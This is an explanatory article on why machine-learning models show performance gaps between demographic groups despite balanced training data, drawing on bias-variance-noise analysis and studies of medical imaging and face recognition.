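# Why models perform unequally across groups even when the training data is balanced

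## Groups, gaps and what it means to balance data

Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, using equal numbers of women and men of matching ages (*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*). Across 50 trained models, balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of patients and the share of healthy people classified correctly) averaged 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men.

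Machine-learning models learn from training data, and researchers measure their performance on separate test data. An average over the whole test set can hide large differences between groups of people, recordings or texts. These differences can remain even when the training data contains equal amounts from each group, as it did in the Alzheimer's study. The usual explanation is that the model had too little data from the group with worse results, and the usual remedy is to collect more until the amounts match. This remedy can fail because the task is harder for one group, the model learns easier patterns first, the labels contain more errors for some people than for others, or the people who wrote the labels disagree about what is right.

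### Groups and gaps

A group is a set of people, recordings, images or texts that share an attribute such as sex, age, accent or language. A group gap is the difference in a model's measured performance between two groups. When there are more than two groups, researchers often compare the one on which the model performs best with the one on which it performs worst. A group's share is the fraction of the training data that comes from that group.

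Groups are rarely uniform, so a performance gap along one attribute can be caused by another. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that performs badly on elderly patients, in data where a larger share of the women than of the men are elderly. Suppose the model is right for 90% of patients under 70 and 70% of older patients, regardless of sex. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men are over 70, its accuracy is 78% for women and 86% for men, an eight-point gap due entirely to age.

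### Balanced in what unit, and with what else equal

Balanced training data contains equal amounts from each group, but data that is balanced in one unit is usually unbalanced in another. One dataset drawn by Klingenberg and colleagues had 216 women and 216 men, but 593 scans of the women and 661 of the men. A hundred hours of speech can come from ten speakers or from a thousand. Text can be measured in units such as tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) or bytes, and a Hindi letter takes three bytes where an English letter takes one.

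The result can depend on whether people or images are balanced. Face identification systems compare a photograph with stored images of many known people. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) varies the number of people and the number of images per person separately in the test data. With equal numbers of men and women, performance for the two groups evened out when about 30% of the images showed men. When the numbers of men and women varied instead, no ratio evened it out.

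Groups with equal counts can still differ in other ways. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, examined face datasets balanced by number of people or images and found that head pose, brightness and image quality still varied freely. They then built a new test set from the same photo collection as one of these datasets. They kept mostly frontal, well-lit, good-quality images and removed photographs filed under the wrong person, but did not equalise the number of people per group. With the decision threshold set on white men, a system wrongly matched two different Asian women at about 53 times the rate for white men on the older, count-balanced set and 16 times the rate on the new one. The gap was smaller, though still large, on the set with uneven counts but more similar image conditions.

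In medicine, the conditions include the stage of the disease. Petersen and colleagues point out that groups differ in how they interact with the health system, so one group's typical recording may come from different equipment and from an earlier or later point in the illness. If a dataset contains a thousand scans of advanced disease from one group and a thousand scans of early disease from another, the groups are balanced only in number.

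### A worked example: equal counts, unequal labels

The labels within each group also matter. A dataset can have the same number of images from each group but different proportions of each label. For example, groups A and B might have 1,000 images each, with 700 showing a disease in group A and 300 in group B.

Suppose something in each image reveals its group, and a model learns only to recognize this. It calls every image from A diseased and every image from B healthy. It is right 700 times out of 1,000 in each group, so its accuracy is 70% in both, with no gap. But its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it detects (also called the true positive rate), is 100% in A and 0% in B. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears, is 0% in A and 100% in B.

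Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) ran a milder version of this with synthetic brain scans in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*. They generated about 1,000 images for each of two groups, one roughly 70% diseased and the other 30%, and gave the first group an extra change in brain shape, unrelated to the disease. When that change was next to the diseased region, the network was almost equally accurate on both groups (88% and 87%), but its sensitivity was 94% in the mostly diseased group and 74% in the other. Without the extra change, sensitivity on the same simulated subjects was 85% and 86%, so the change had caused the difference.

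They could repair it without new images by weighting each image according to its group and label. In the worked example, a weight of 5/7 on each of the 700 images and 5/3 on each of the 300 makes every combination of group and label count as 500. With such weights, sensitivity in the synthetic scans was 84% and 85%. Overall accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.3% because the test images had the same lopsided labels and the shortcut had been producing correct answers. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem from the start by using the same number of chest X-rays from each sex for each disease.

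### Measures of performance

Five measures recur in the experiments on group gaps.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases that the model gets right | 90 right out of 100: 90% |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing | Positives score 0.9 and 0.4, negatives 0.6 and 0.2; three of the four pairs are in the right order: 0.75 |
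| Dice score | Overlap between the region that a model outlines and the correct region: twice the shared area over the sum of both areas | Two outlines of 100 pixels share 80: 0.80 |
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken | One wrong and one missing in ten: 20% |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy | Groups at 95%, 91% and 78%: 78% |

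Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing groups whose shares of positive cases differ. A model that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate in a group where one person in ten is ill and 70% accurate where three in ten are, though it detects no illness in either group. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on those shares. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found that a skin lesion classifier's accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, but the differences mostly followed the groups' shares of malignant lesions, and AUC showed no significant gap.

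AUC can also miss a gap, because it averages over all decision thresholds while a clinic uses only one. In chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found that a model wrongly gave patients with a disease the label "no finding" more often in some racial groups than in others, although AUC did not differ significantly. The model ranked cases about equally well in each group, but the single threshold fell at a different point in each group's distribution of scores.

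The gap between two groups can also be measured in more than one way. Word error rates of 2% and 4% differ by two points and rates of 20% and 40% differ by twenty, but in both cases one rate is double the other. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, therefore report both the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's and the difference between those rates divided by the overall rate.

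### The belief that under-representation explains poor service

Many people believe that models perform poorly for a group because the group is under-represented in their training data. This was reasonable, since audits had found under-representation and poor performance together. In the best-known audit, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two public face datasets then used as benchmarks.

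The link between the two findings was an inference. The companies had not disclosed what training data they used, so outsiders could not check whether darker-skinned women were scarce in it.

Later audits are structured similarly. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, compared automatic transcripts of patients talking with home healthcare nurses. With one Amazon transcription service, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites the result as a warning about systems trained on non-representative data. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, use a broader definition, in which unequal results across groups can stem from sparse data, skewed data or modelling decisions. They also found that developers report little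 about bias in their own models, and that outside evaluators cover it better but cannot authoritatively report where the training data came from.

People often confuse three claims: that imbalance can cause gaps, that balancing reduces some gaps, and that balancing removes all gaps. Only the third is in dispute.

There is good evidence that imbalanced training data can cause performance gaps. For instance, Larrazabal and colleagues found that their X-ray models did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training. But imbalance does not always cause a gap. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) cites a commercial skin-cancer classifier that had mostly male training data but no statistically significant sex gap.

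There is also good evidence that balancing helps in some cases. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares fake-video detectors trained on two datasets, each with about 2,370 real and 2,370 fake clips. Only one dataset was balanced across demographic groups, and training on it gave better detection and smaller gaps between groups on the same test videos. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports a more mixed result. A classifier trained on an existing face dataset recognised 55.0% of Black women as women and 92.5% of Black men as men. With a purpose-built balanced dataset, the figures were 72.1% and 73.5%. The gap almost closed, but more than half of the reduction came from worse results for men, which is known as levelling down.

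Raumanns and colleagues found that balancing training sets of skin lesion images closed the gap between the sexes but not the gap between age groups. They first built sets with seven mixes of the sexes, from all male to all female, keeping ages matched and the numbers of benign and malignant lesions equal. Their basic model did better on men after training on mostly male sets, about equally well on both sexes at 50/50, and better on women when trained on women alone. When they varied age instead, with the sexes equal, results were best for the youngest patients in every mix, including one with equal numbers of images from each of five age brackets. With only five random seeds per mix, the team ran no significance tests, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the size of any single gap.

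### Gaps that arise by chance

A measured gap between groups can be an accident of the test set, so the first step is to check that it is real. If a model is right for 90 of the 100 people tested from one group, its accuracy on everyone like them could plausibly lie between about 83% and 94%, so a score of 85% for another group would be weak evidence of a real difference. The uncertainty is greater when there are few positive cases. Each test set in the Alzheimer's study held only 18 patients with the disease, about nine of each sex, so missing one patient changed the sensitivity for that sex by about 11 points. The team therefore repeated the work over ten random divisions of the data, with five training runs on each.

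A gap that looks large may therefore be inconclusive. *Early diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease using machine learning* describes another classifier, tested partly on the same database. It scored 0.875 for women and 0.749 for men on the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.219), but this is only weak evidence that no gap exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures how often this kind of test misses a real gap. When a gap of 0.15 was planted in a subgroup, the test detected it in about 9% of runs if the subgroup had five members and about 95% if it had 120. The paper recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved.

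Testing many groups brings the opposite risk. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons between groups that do not differ will produce one false alarm on average. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that ignoring estimation error leads to both false alarms and missed harms. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) takes a common approach, computing a confidence interval around each group's score and using a stricter significance threshold as the number of comparisons grows. For AUC, the interval comes from recomputing the score on 1,000 random resamples of the group.

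Such intervals describe uncertainty about the test set for one trained model. Results also vary with the training seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order in which the model sees the data. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times on the same census data to predict income. The gap between women and men varied widely from run to run, while overall performance barely changed. Changing only the order of the data produced all of this variation, while changing only the network's starting weights produced little of it. They traced the variation to under-represented groups, whose predictions were the least stable, and found that the last few updates before training stopped strongly influenced the gap. Ginjala and colleagues found the same effect in speech recognition when they retrained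 one system with six seeds. The worst-served group's word error rate ranged over 4.68 points across the seeds, compared with an interval of 1.76 points from the test set of a single run.

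## Which parts of a group's error balancing can reduce

A gap that persists across test sets and training runs can come from the choice of model, too little data or the task itself, and balancing the data does not help with all three. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) separated these sources in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* by dividing each group's error into bias, variance and noise. Petersen and colleagues based their account of unequal performance in medicine on the same division.

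### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training one model on each. For any person in the test data, four numbers matter:

- *f*, the prediction of one of these models
- *m*, the average prediction of all of them
- *y*, the true outcome, such as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy
- *b*, the best possible prediction, which is the average outcome among all members of the group with the same inputs

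A group's expected squared error, averaged over its members and over the training sets, is then a sum of three terms:

E[(f − y)²] = E[(m − b)²] + E[(f − m)²] + E[(b − y)²]

The term with *m* and *b* is the squared bias, which is large when models of this kind err in the same direction whatever data they train on. The term with *f* and *m* is the variance, which is large when a different training set would change the prediction a lot. The term with *b* and *y* is the noise, also called the irreducible or Bayes error. It remains even if the model predicts *b* for everyone, because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes.

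Suppose 70% of the women whose scans look alike are ill, so *b* is 0.7. Half of the models predict 0.5 for these women and half predict 0.7, so *m* is 0.6. The squared bias and the variance are each 0.01. The noise is 0.21, which is the average squared error of predicting 0.7, since that prediction is off by 0.3 for the women who are ill and by 0.7 for the others. The total error is 0.23, and a perfect model would still have an error of 0.21.

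Petersen and colleagues define the intrinsic difficulty of a task for a group as the performance of an optimal model, measured against the true labels in the population where the model will be used. For squared error, the optimal model's error is the noise term, which depends on the available inputs as well as the group. Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, so measuring one of them can reduce it.

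The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in squared bias, variance, and noise. These differences can cancel out, so equal errors do not show that a model serves both groups as well as it could.

Error rates are harder to divide into parts because variance does not always add to them. Chen and colleagues show that variance raises the error rate on cases where most of the models make the best guess, but lowers it where most make the wrong one, because the models that disagree with the majority are then right. Extra data that makes the models agree more can therefore raise the error rate on cases they tend to get wrong.

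### What a group's share can change

The training set determines *f*, and through it *m*, but it does not affect *y* or *b*, because how often people with given inputs are ill does not depend on who is in the dataset. Squared bias and variance both involve the models' predictions, so changing a group's share of the training data can change them. Noise involves only *b* and *y*, so it is the same whether the group supplies 10% or 90% of the data. Balancing can therefore remove the part of a gap that comes from bias and variance, but not the part that comes from noise.

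This holds as long as the inputs, the outcome and the population stay the same. If a hospital collects extra scans with a better scanner and also uses that scanner for future patients, any drop in noise would come from the better images, not the new balance.

Groups usually differ in noise. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analysed six ways in which the data of two groups can differ, and optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of them. This is true even when inputs and outcomes are related in the same way in both groups. Suppose patients with clear scans have a 95% chance of being ill, and patients with ambiguous scans have a 50% chance. The noise is 0.0475 for a clear scan and 0.25 for an ambiguous one. If 10% of group A's scans and 40% of group B's are ambiguous,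 the noise averages 0.068 in A and 0.129 in B.

Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected error in both only if it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. Without new information, equality therefore requires levelling down. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, studied the same limit by estimating the highest accuracy any classifier could reach for a given permitted gap between groups. On standard tabular datasets, existing methods for reducing gaps already came close to this limit. The limit was lower when one group had more missing values than another, a problem that better data collection could fix.

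### When under-representation does harm

Having a small share of the training data does a group little harm when the same rule works for both groups and the model can learn it from either. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) describe the extreme case, where group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model ignores it. Only the total number of examples then matters, not the mix of groups.

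When two groups share the same slopes in a linear model but have different starting levels, the squared error for a group is roughly the noise multiplied by (1 + 1/n), where n is the number of examples from that group, plus a part that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. With ten examples from the group, the 1/n term adds 10% of the noise to its error, and with a thousand it adds 0.1%. A minority group can therefore be small without much added error if the model has only one thing to learn from it.

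A group's results sometimes improve when its share of the training data shrinks. In an earlier study of Alzheimer's scans, Petersen and colleagues found that training on a larger share of women slightly improved results for men too. They suggest that this can happen when a similar rule predicts the label in both groups and one group's examples show that rule more clearly.

Under-representation does harm when the groups need different rules and the model can learn only one. Suppose that, for the same inputs, the average outcome is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and nothing in the inputs reveals the group. A model trained to minimise average error will predict a weighted average of the two. If A supplies 90% of the data, the prediction is 0.76, and the squared bias is 0.002 for A and 0.130 for B. With equal amounts of data, the prediction is 0.6 and the squared bias is 0.04 for both. Balancing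 closes the gap, partly by making the model worse for A, and neither group gets its best prediction. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that, for linear models, the bias term grows with the distance between the two groups' best rules.

The only remedies Petersen and colleagues see in this situation are separate predictions for each group or extra inputs that explain why the outcomes differ. However, separate models each have less data to learn from, and when Chen and colleagues tried them in preliminary tests, error rates rose for both groups.

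A flexible model can use a different rule for each group, but it may have too few minority examples to learn the minority's rule. The chest X-ray models of Larrazabal and colleagues probably had this problem. Petersen and colleagues point out that a network can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, so it could in principle apply a different rule to each sex. Larrazabal's models still did clearly worse on the minority sex than models trained on that sex alone. Training minimises the average error over all examples, so the majority influences the result most. With few minority examples, the predictions for that group also vary more from one training set to the next.

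Even when groups share a single rule, the effect of rebalancing can depend on the size of the model. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a simple linear model trained on two groups with the same rule and perfect labels. The groups differ only in the scale of their inputs, as when two hospitals record the same measurement in different units. As the model grows, each group's error rises and falls more than once. If 300 of 1,000 examples come from the group with the larger scale, the error peaks when the model has about 300 features and again at about 1,000. The result requires a large difference in scale and more input variables than examples. Under those conditions, changing the groups' shares moves the first peak, which can raise or lower the error of a model of a given size.

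### A worked example

Suppose that group A has 3,000 training examples and group B has 1,000. Tripling B's data balances the groups. Assume that the variance for each group is inversely proportional to the amount of its own data, and that nothing else changes.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Group B, 1,000 examples | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
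| Group B, 3,000 examples | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The gap falls from 0.11 to 0.05, and the remaining gap is due entirely to noise. More data for B alone would narrow it further, but B's error cannot fall below 0.11, which is above A's current 0.09. With unlimited data for both groups, A's error would be 0.06 and B's would be 0.11, so the gap would again be 0.05.

### Estimating the terms from data

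Real datasets do not come with these numbers, so researchers have to estimate them indirectly. Variance is the easiest to estimate. Researchers train models on many resamples of the training data and see how much the predictions differ. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, using 101 models at a time on common fairness benchmarks. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the gap in false positive rates between racial groups averaged 2.1 percentage points for individual logistic regression models, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

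They then combined the models' votes and declined to predict where the models disagreed too much. Gaps between groups were small or absent in almost every task, which suggests that variance had caused much of the unfairness reported earlier. One of the two exceptions was a census dataset on income, where a gap between men and women remained.

Chen and colleagues used learning curves to estimate how much of a gap more data could remove. A learning curve shows a group's error as the training set grows, and it often follows the formula

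error = α·n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the floor that it approaches. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, the error is 0.20 at 400 examples, 0.15 at 1,600 and 0.12 at 10,000. If two groups' curves are still falling towards the same floor, more data should close the gap. If they have levelled off at different heights, more data of the same kind will not.

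Chen and colleagues drew the curves by training models on random subsets of increasing size, keeping at least 20% of the data for testing and averaging over 50 trials. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) used the same method on a population register, retraining its best model on 30 random subsets at most sizes and on one subset each at two and three million records.

Chen and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds on the noise. One method checks how often a person's nearest neighbours in the data, the people with the most similar inputs, have a different outcome. If very similar people often have different outcomes, no model using those inputs can predict the outcomes well.

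### Three real datasets

The census data covered 32,561 people, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, and it wrongly labelled 11.1% of other men and 3.3% of other women as high earners (false alarms). Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false alarms. By these estimates, more data would close about a third of the remaining gap in missed high earners and none of the gap in false alarms. The estimate for missed high earners is unreliable, because the margin of error on the women's rate alone was 6.4 points.

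The nearest-neighbour method put the lowest possible error rate between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. This suggests a real difference in noise, which is likely because about 30% of the men but only 10% of the women were high earners, making men's incomes harder to guess. However, a second method gave 0.1% to 4.0% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. The two ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. Both methods suggest more noise for men, but neither reliably measures how much.

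Chen and colleagues also looked for places where extra inputs might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. They suggest that the available variables explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, and that finer job categories could narrow the gap.

The second dataset held clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would die in hospital. Group size did not explain the errors. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up about 3% of the data and White patients about 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but very different error rates. Some gaps narrowed with more data, but among cancer patients, whose error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, the learning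 curves suggested that more notes would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories for these patients.

The third task was to predict the rating in a book review from its text. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The fitted floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the gap came from bias and variance rather than noise. Floors this low are hard to believe, because they would mean that a review's text determines its rating almost exactly. A direct test supports the conclusion better. When the team kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books until the numbers matched, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

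### Limits of the estimates

All of these methods compare predictions with the recorded labels, and the true labels are rarely available. Petersen and colleagues warn that errors in the labels can distort every estimate, including the apparent difficulty of the task.

The noise is also impossible to observe directly. Each patient has one outcome, and with detailed inputs no two patients are identical, so nobody can count how often the same inputs lead to different results. An alternative is to ask many people to label the same item and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can fail. On a two-class version of a standard image dataset, the estimated minimum error was higher than the error an existing model had already achieved. The estimate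 came from people who had seen shrunken images, while the original labels came from full-size ones, so it applied to a harder task.

Fitted learning curves can be unstable. Rolf and colleagues extended the learning-curve formula with separate terms for a group's own data and for the whole dataset. In their skin lesion images, data from older patients appeared to help with younger ones, but not the reverse. The fitted floors, which estimate the error that would remain however much data was added, were less informative. The floor was zero for reviews of fantasy books, with a standard deviation of 0.72, and 0.41 for reviews of history books. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) fitted the same formula to its own data and found that small changes in the method or the choice of data points changed the results considerably.

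Even when the floor δ is estimated accurately, it combines noise with any bias that more data cannot remove. If the true relationship is U-shaped and the model can only fit a straight line, its error will level off however much data it gets, and a more flexible model would do better. The floor can also depend on the mix of groups, as in the example where one prediction had to serve two groups with different rules. Comparing models helps separate noise from bias, because for squared error the noise is the same for every model with the same inputs, so any difference in their error must come from bias or variance. If several very different models level off at the same error, noise is the more likely explanation, although the models could still share the same bias.

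## Tasks that are harder for one group: evidence from medical and face images

The best-studied candidates for tasks that are intrinsically harder for one group involve medical and face images, because researchers have balanced the training data for several of these tasks and still measured a gap. They have found it much more difficult to show that the gap remains because the task itself is harder for one group.

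### Two sources of intrinsic difficulty

Petersen and colleagues trace differences in intrinsic difficulty to two sources. One is that some measurements carry less information about some people. In a frontal chest X-ray, for example, breast tissue obscures part of the lungs. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), the breast's shadow can hide a patch of diseased lung or confuse radiologists, so they often examine the lowest parts of the lungs less effectively in women. Petersen and colleagues add that abdominal ultrasound scans, and electrical recordings of muscles through the skin, are of lower quality in obese patients.

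The other reason a task can be harder for one group is that the inputs omit a cause of the outcome that matters more in that group. Petersen and colleagues give hormones as an example. Fluctuating hormone levels in women affect many diagnoses, while men's levels are more stable, so diagnosis by a model without hormone measurements will typically be harder in women. They cite earlier work for this but do not test it.

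Suppose people have a certain disease when a blood marker plus the effect of a hormone exceeds 10. In men the hormone always adds 2, so the marker alone is enough to diagnose them perfectly, since men are ill exactly when it is above 8. In women the hormone adds 0 half of the time and 4 the other half. A woman with a marker between 6 and 10 therefore has an even chance of being ill, which makes the noise for her 0.25. If 40% of women fall in that range, the noise averages 0.10 for women and zero for men. Measuring the hormone as well would reduce the noise for women to zero.

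### Breast tissue and chest drains

The chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues seemed to offer a real case. They used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases, and varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Averaged over the diseases, the harm to the underrepresented sex was already significant when it made up 25% of the training set, but raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% brought it no significant gain.

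For some diseases, the model performed worse on women than on men even when it was trained only on women. Petersen and colleagues give the examples of pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse). They found no disease for which the model clearly performed worse on men even when trained only on men, and suggested breast tissue as a possible reason.

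Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether the performance gap between the sexes arises because breast tissue hides the lungs. They cut off the lower two fifths of every X-ray, leaving the part above the breasts, and retrained the models. If breast tissue had been hiding the lungs, the crop should have reduced performance more for men than for women, because the removed area was clearly visible only in men's X-rays. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, and the gap did not close.

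Weng and colleagues also compared the NIH images with CheXpert, another large public collection. For pneumothorax, models performed better on men in NIH, whatever the share of women in the training data, but better on women in CheXpert. Breast tissue alone cannot explain a gap that changes direction, because it is present in both collections. When the researchers trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, regardless of which collection the model had trained on. They concluded that the main causes were specific to the datasets. Breast tissue could still play a smaller part. If it lowered women's results by two points, for example, a five-point dataset effect in their favour would hide it.

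A year later the same laboratory identified a likely dataset effect. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) clustered X-rays that the network represented similarly, then checked what the clusters where the models performed worst had in common. For pneumothorax, the common factor was chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The models gave higher scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

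In the NIH images, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a chest drain, compared with 42.8% of women, which made the men's cases easier to spot. In CheXpert, the rates among patients with a pneumothorax were almost equal, but 23.0% of men without one had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so men were exposed to more false alarms. Drains could therefore explain why the gap favoured men in the NIH images and women in CheXpert. On the CheXpert figures, a model that looked only for drains would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women.

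On CheXpert, Olesen and colleagues then built a test set in which men and women had drains equally often. The difference between the sexes, which had been highly significant on the original mix (p < 0.001), was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though the team had drain labels for only 972 CheXpert images and could have missed a small remaining difference. They could not repeat the test on NIH, where they had drain labels only for patients with a pneumothorax.

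### Brain, heart and skin

In the Alzheimer's study, Klingenberg and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the better results in women. A badly placed decision threshold could not explain the gap, because the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was also higher for women (0.950) than for men (0.862). The women also did not have more advanced disease. Two of three clinical scores showed no difference between the sexes, and the third suggested slightly more severe disease in men in six of the ten datasets, which should have made the men's cases easier to detect.

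One remaining explanation is that men withstand Alzheimer's better than women. A man can have more of the disease's brain changes before his memory suffers, so healthy men's scans may look more like patients' scans. This difference would affect the outcome without being visible in the scans, and more scans would not remove the resulting errors.

Another explanation is that the disease is more varied in men. Klingenberg and colleagues cite a study of the same database in which female patients formed one cluster and male patients formed two. In their own network, the importance of each brain area also varied 10% to 30% more among male patients than among female patients. Unlike noise, this variety can be learned if a model sees enough examples of each pattern. Each training set held 90 people with Alzheimer's, about 45 of them men. If those men split evenly into two types, the network had only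 22 or 23 examples of each, and more data might narrow the gap. Training a separate model for each sex would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the team judged it infeasible because accuracy fell sharply when they trained on a balanced dataset of half the size.

In *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) trained networks to outline the heart's chambers and muscle in MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Each training set held 176 people, and the networks scored higher on the minority group when the two groups were equal in number. With equal numbers of Black and White people, the median Dice score was 0.964 for Black people and 0.952 for White people. With equal numbers of Asian and White people, it was 0.972 for Asian people and 0.944 for White people.

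A shortage of White people in the training data does not explain these results, because the score for White people was almost the same with 88 of them in the training set as with 176. Lee and colleagues suggest that White people's hearts vary more in shape, which would make the task inherently harder. However, the White people in their sample were also older, averaging 64.8 years, compared with 58.9 for Black people and 60.6 for Asian people. An earlier study by the team examined several possible confounders and found none that explained the racial differences, and the team left the question open. Estimates of heart function based on the outlines showed no clear gap between the groups.

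For skin lesions, the performance gap between age groups persisted in every age mix that Raumanns and colleagues tried. They suggest that wrinkles, uneven pigment and visible blood vessels make lesions harder to recognise on older skin. This is plausible, but their choice of age brackets may also have contributed. The youngest bracket ran from birth to 50, while the next three covered ten years each. Within the youngest bracket, malignant lesions came mostly from patients close to 50 and benign ones from patients of all ages, so a model could partly separate the two by how old the skin looked. One version of the model also predicted each patient's age. After balanced training, its age predictions correlated with true age at 0.47 within the youngest bracket and at about 0.1 or less within the others.

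The experiment also did not test whether more images of the oldest patients would help, because both training sets contained about 820 images of people over 80. This age group made up 20% of the balanced set and 35% of the set weighted towards older patients, but the second set was much smaller.

### Face recognition after balanced training

Face recognition systems give each pair of photographs a similarity score and declare a match if the score passes a threshold. A system makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person. Both errors are often more common for women than for men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Pangelinan et al., 2023) reviews experiments on the reasons, many of them led by Vítor Albiero.

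A common explanation was that the training sets contained more men. Albiero and colleagues trained networks from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of images. On all four test sets, the networks still separated women less well than men. In a larger experiment they varied the share of men while keeping every training set at about 22,500 people and 1.9 million images. They then measured accuracy on photographs in the style of police mugshots:

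| Men in training set | White men | White women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.91% | 97.71% | 94.79% | 98.35% |
| 25% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 99.43% | 98.85% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 99.72% | 98.44% |
| 75% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 99.78% | 98.58% |
| 100% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 99.81% | 97.88% |

When the training set had equal numbers of men and women, results were better for men by 1.8 points among white people and 1.3 points among African Americans. Results were better for women only when the training set had no men, mostly because men's results became much worse. White women's best result, from training on women alone, was worse than white men's result from balanced training.

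Albiero and colleagues then used a program to mark which parts of each test photograph showed the face, leaving out hair and neck. In the mugshot-style photographs, the face filled 25% to 45% of the image for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces, and their heads were smaller on average, so the system had less of the face to compare.

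To test whether this mattered, the team equalised the visible area. They masked every image outside the region where women's faces usually appeared, then paired each photograph of a woman with one of a man that showed nearly the same parts of the face. They did not change the recognition network, which had trained on 2.6 times as many men as women. The gap in false non-matches disappeared or slightly reversed among white people and African Americans, and narrowed among Asian people. This is strong evidence for the suspected cause, because the researchers changed it without changing the training data. The masking is not a remedy, though, because it equalised the groups partly by hiding parts of men's faces.

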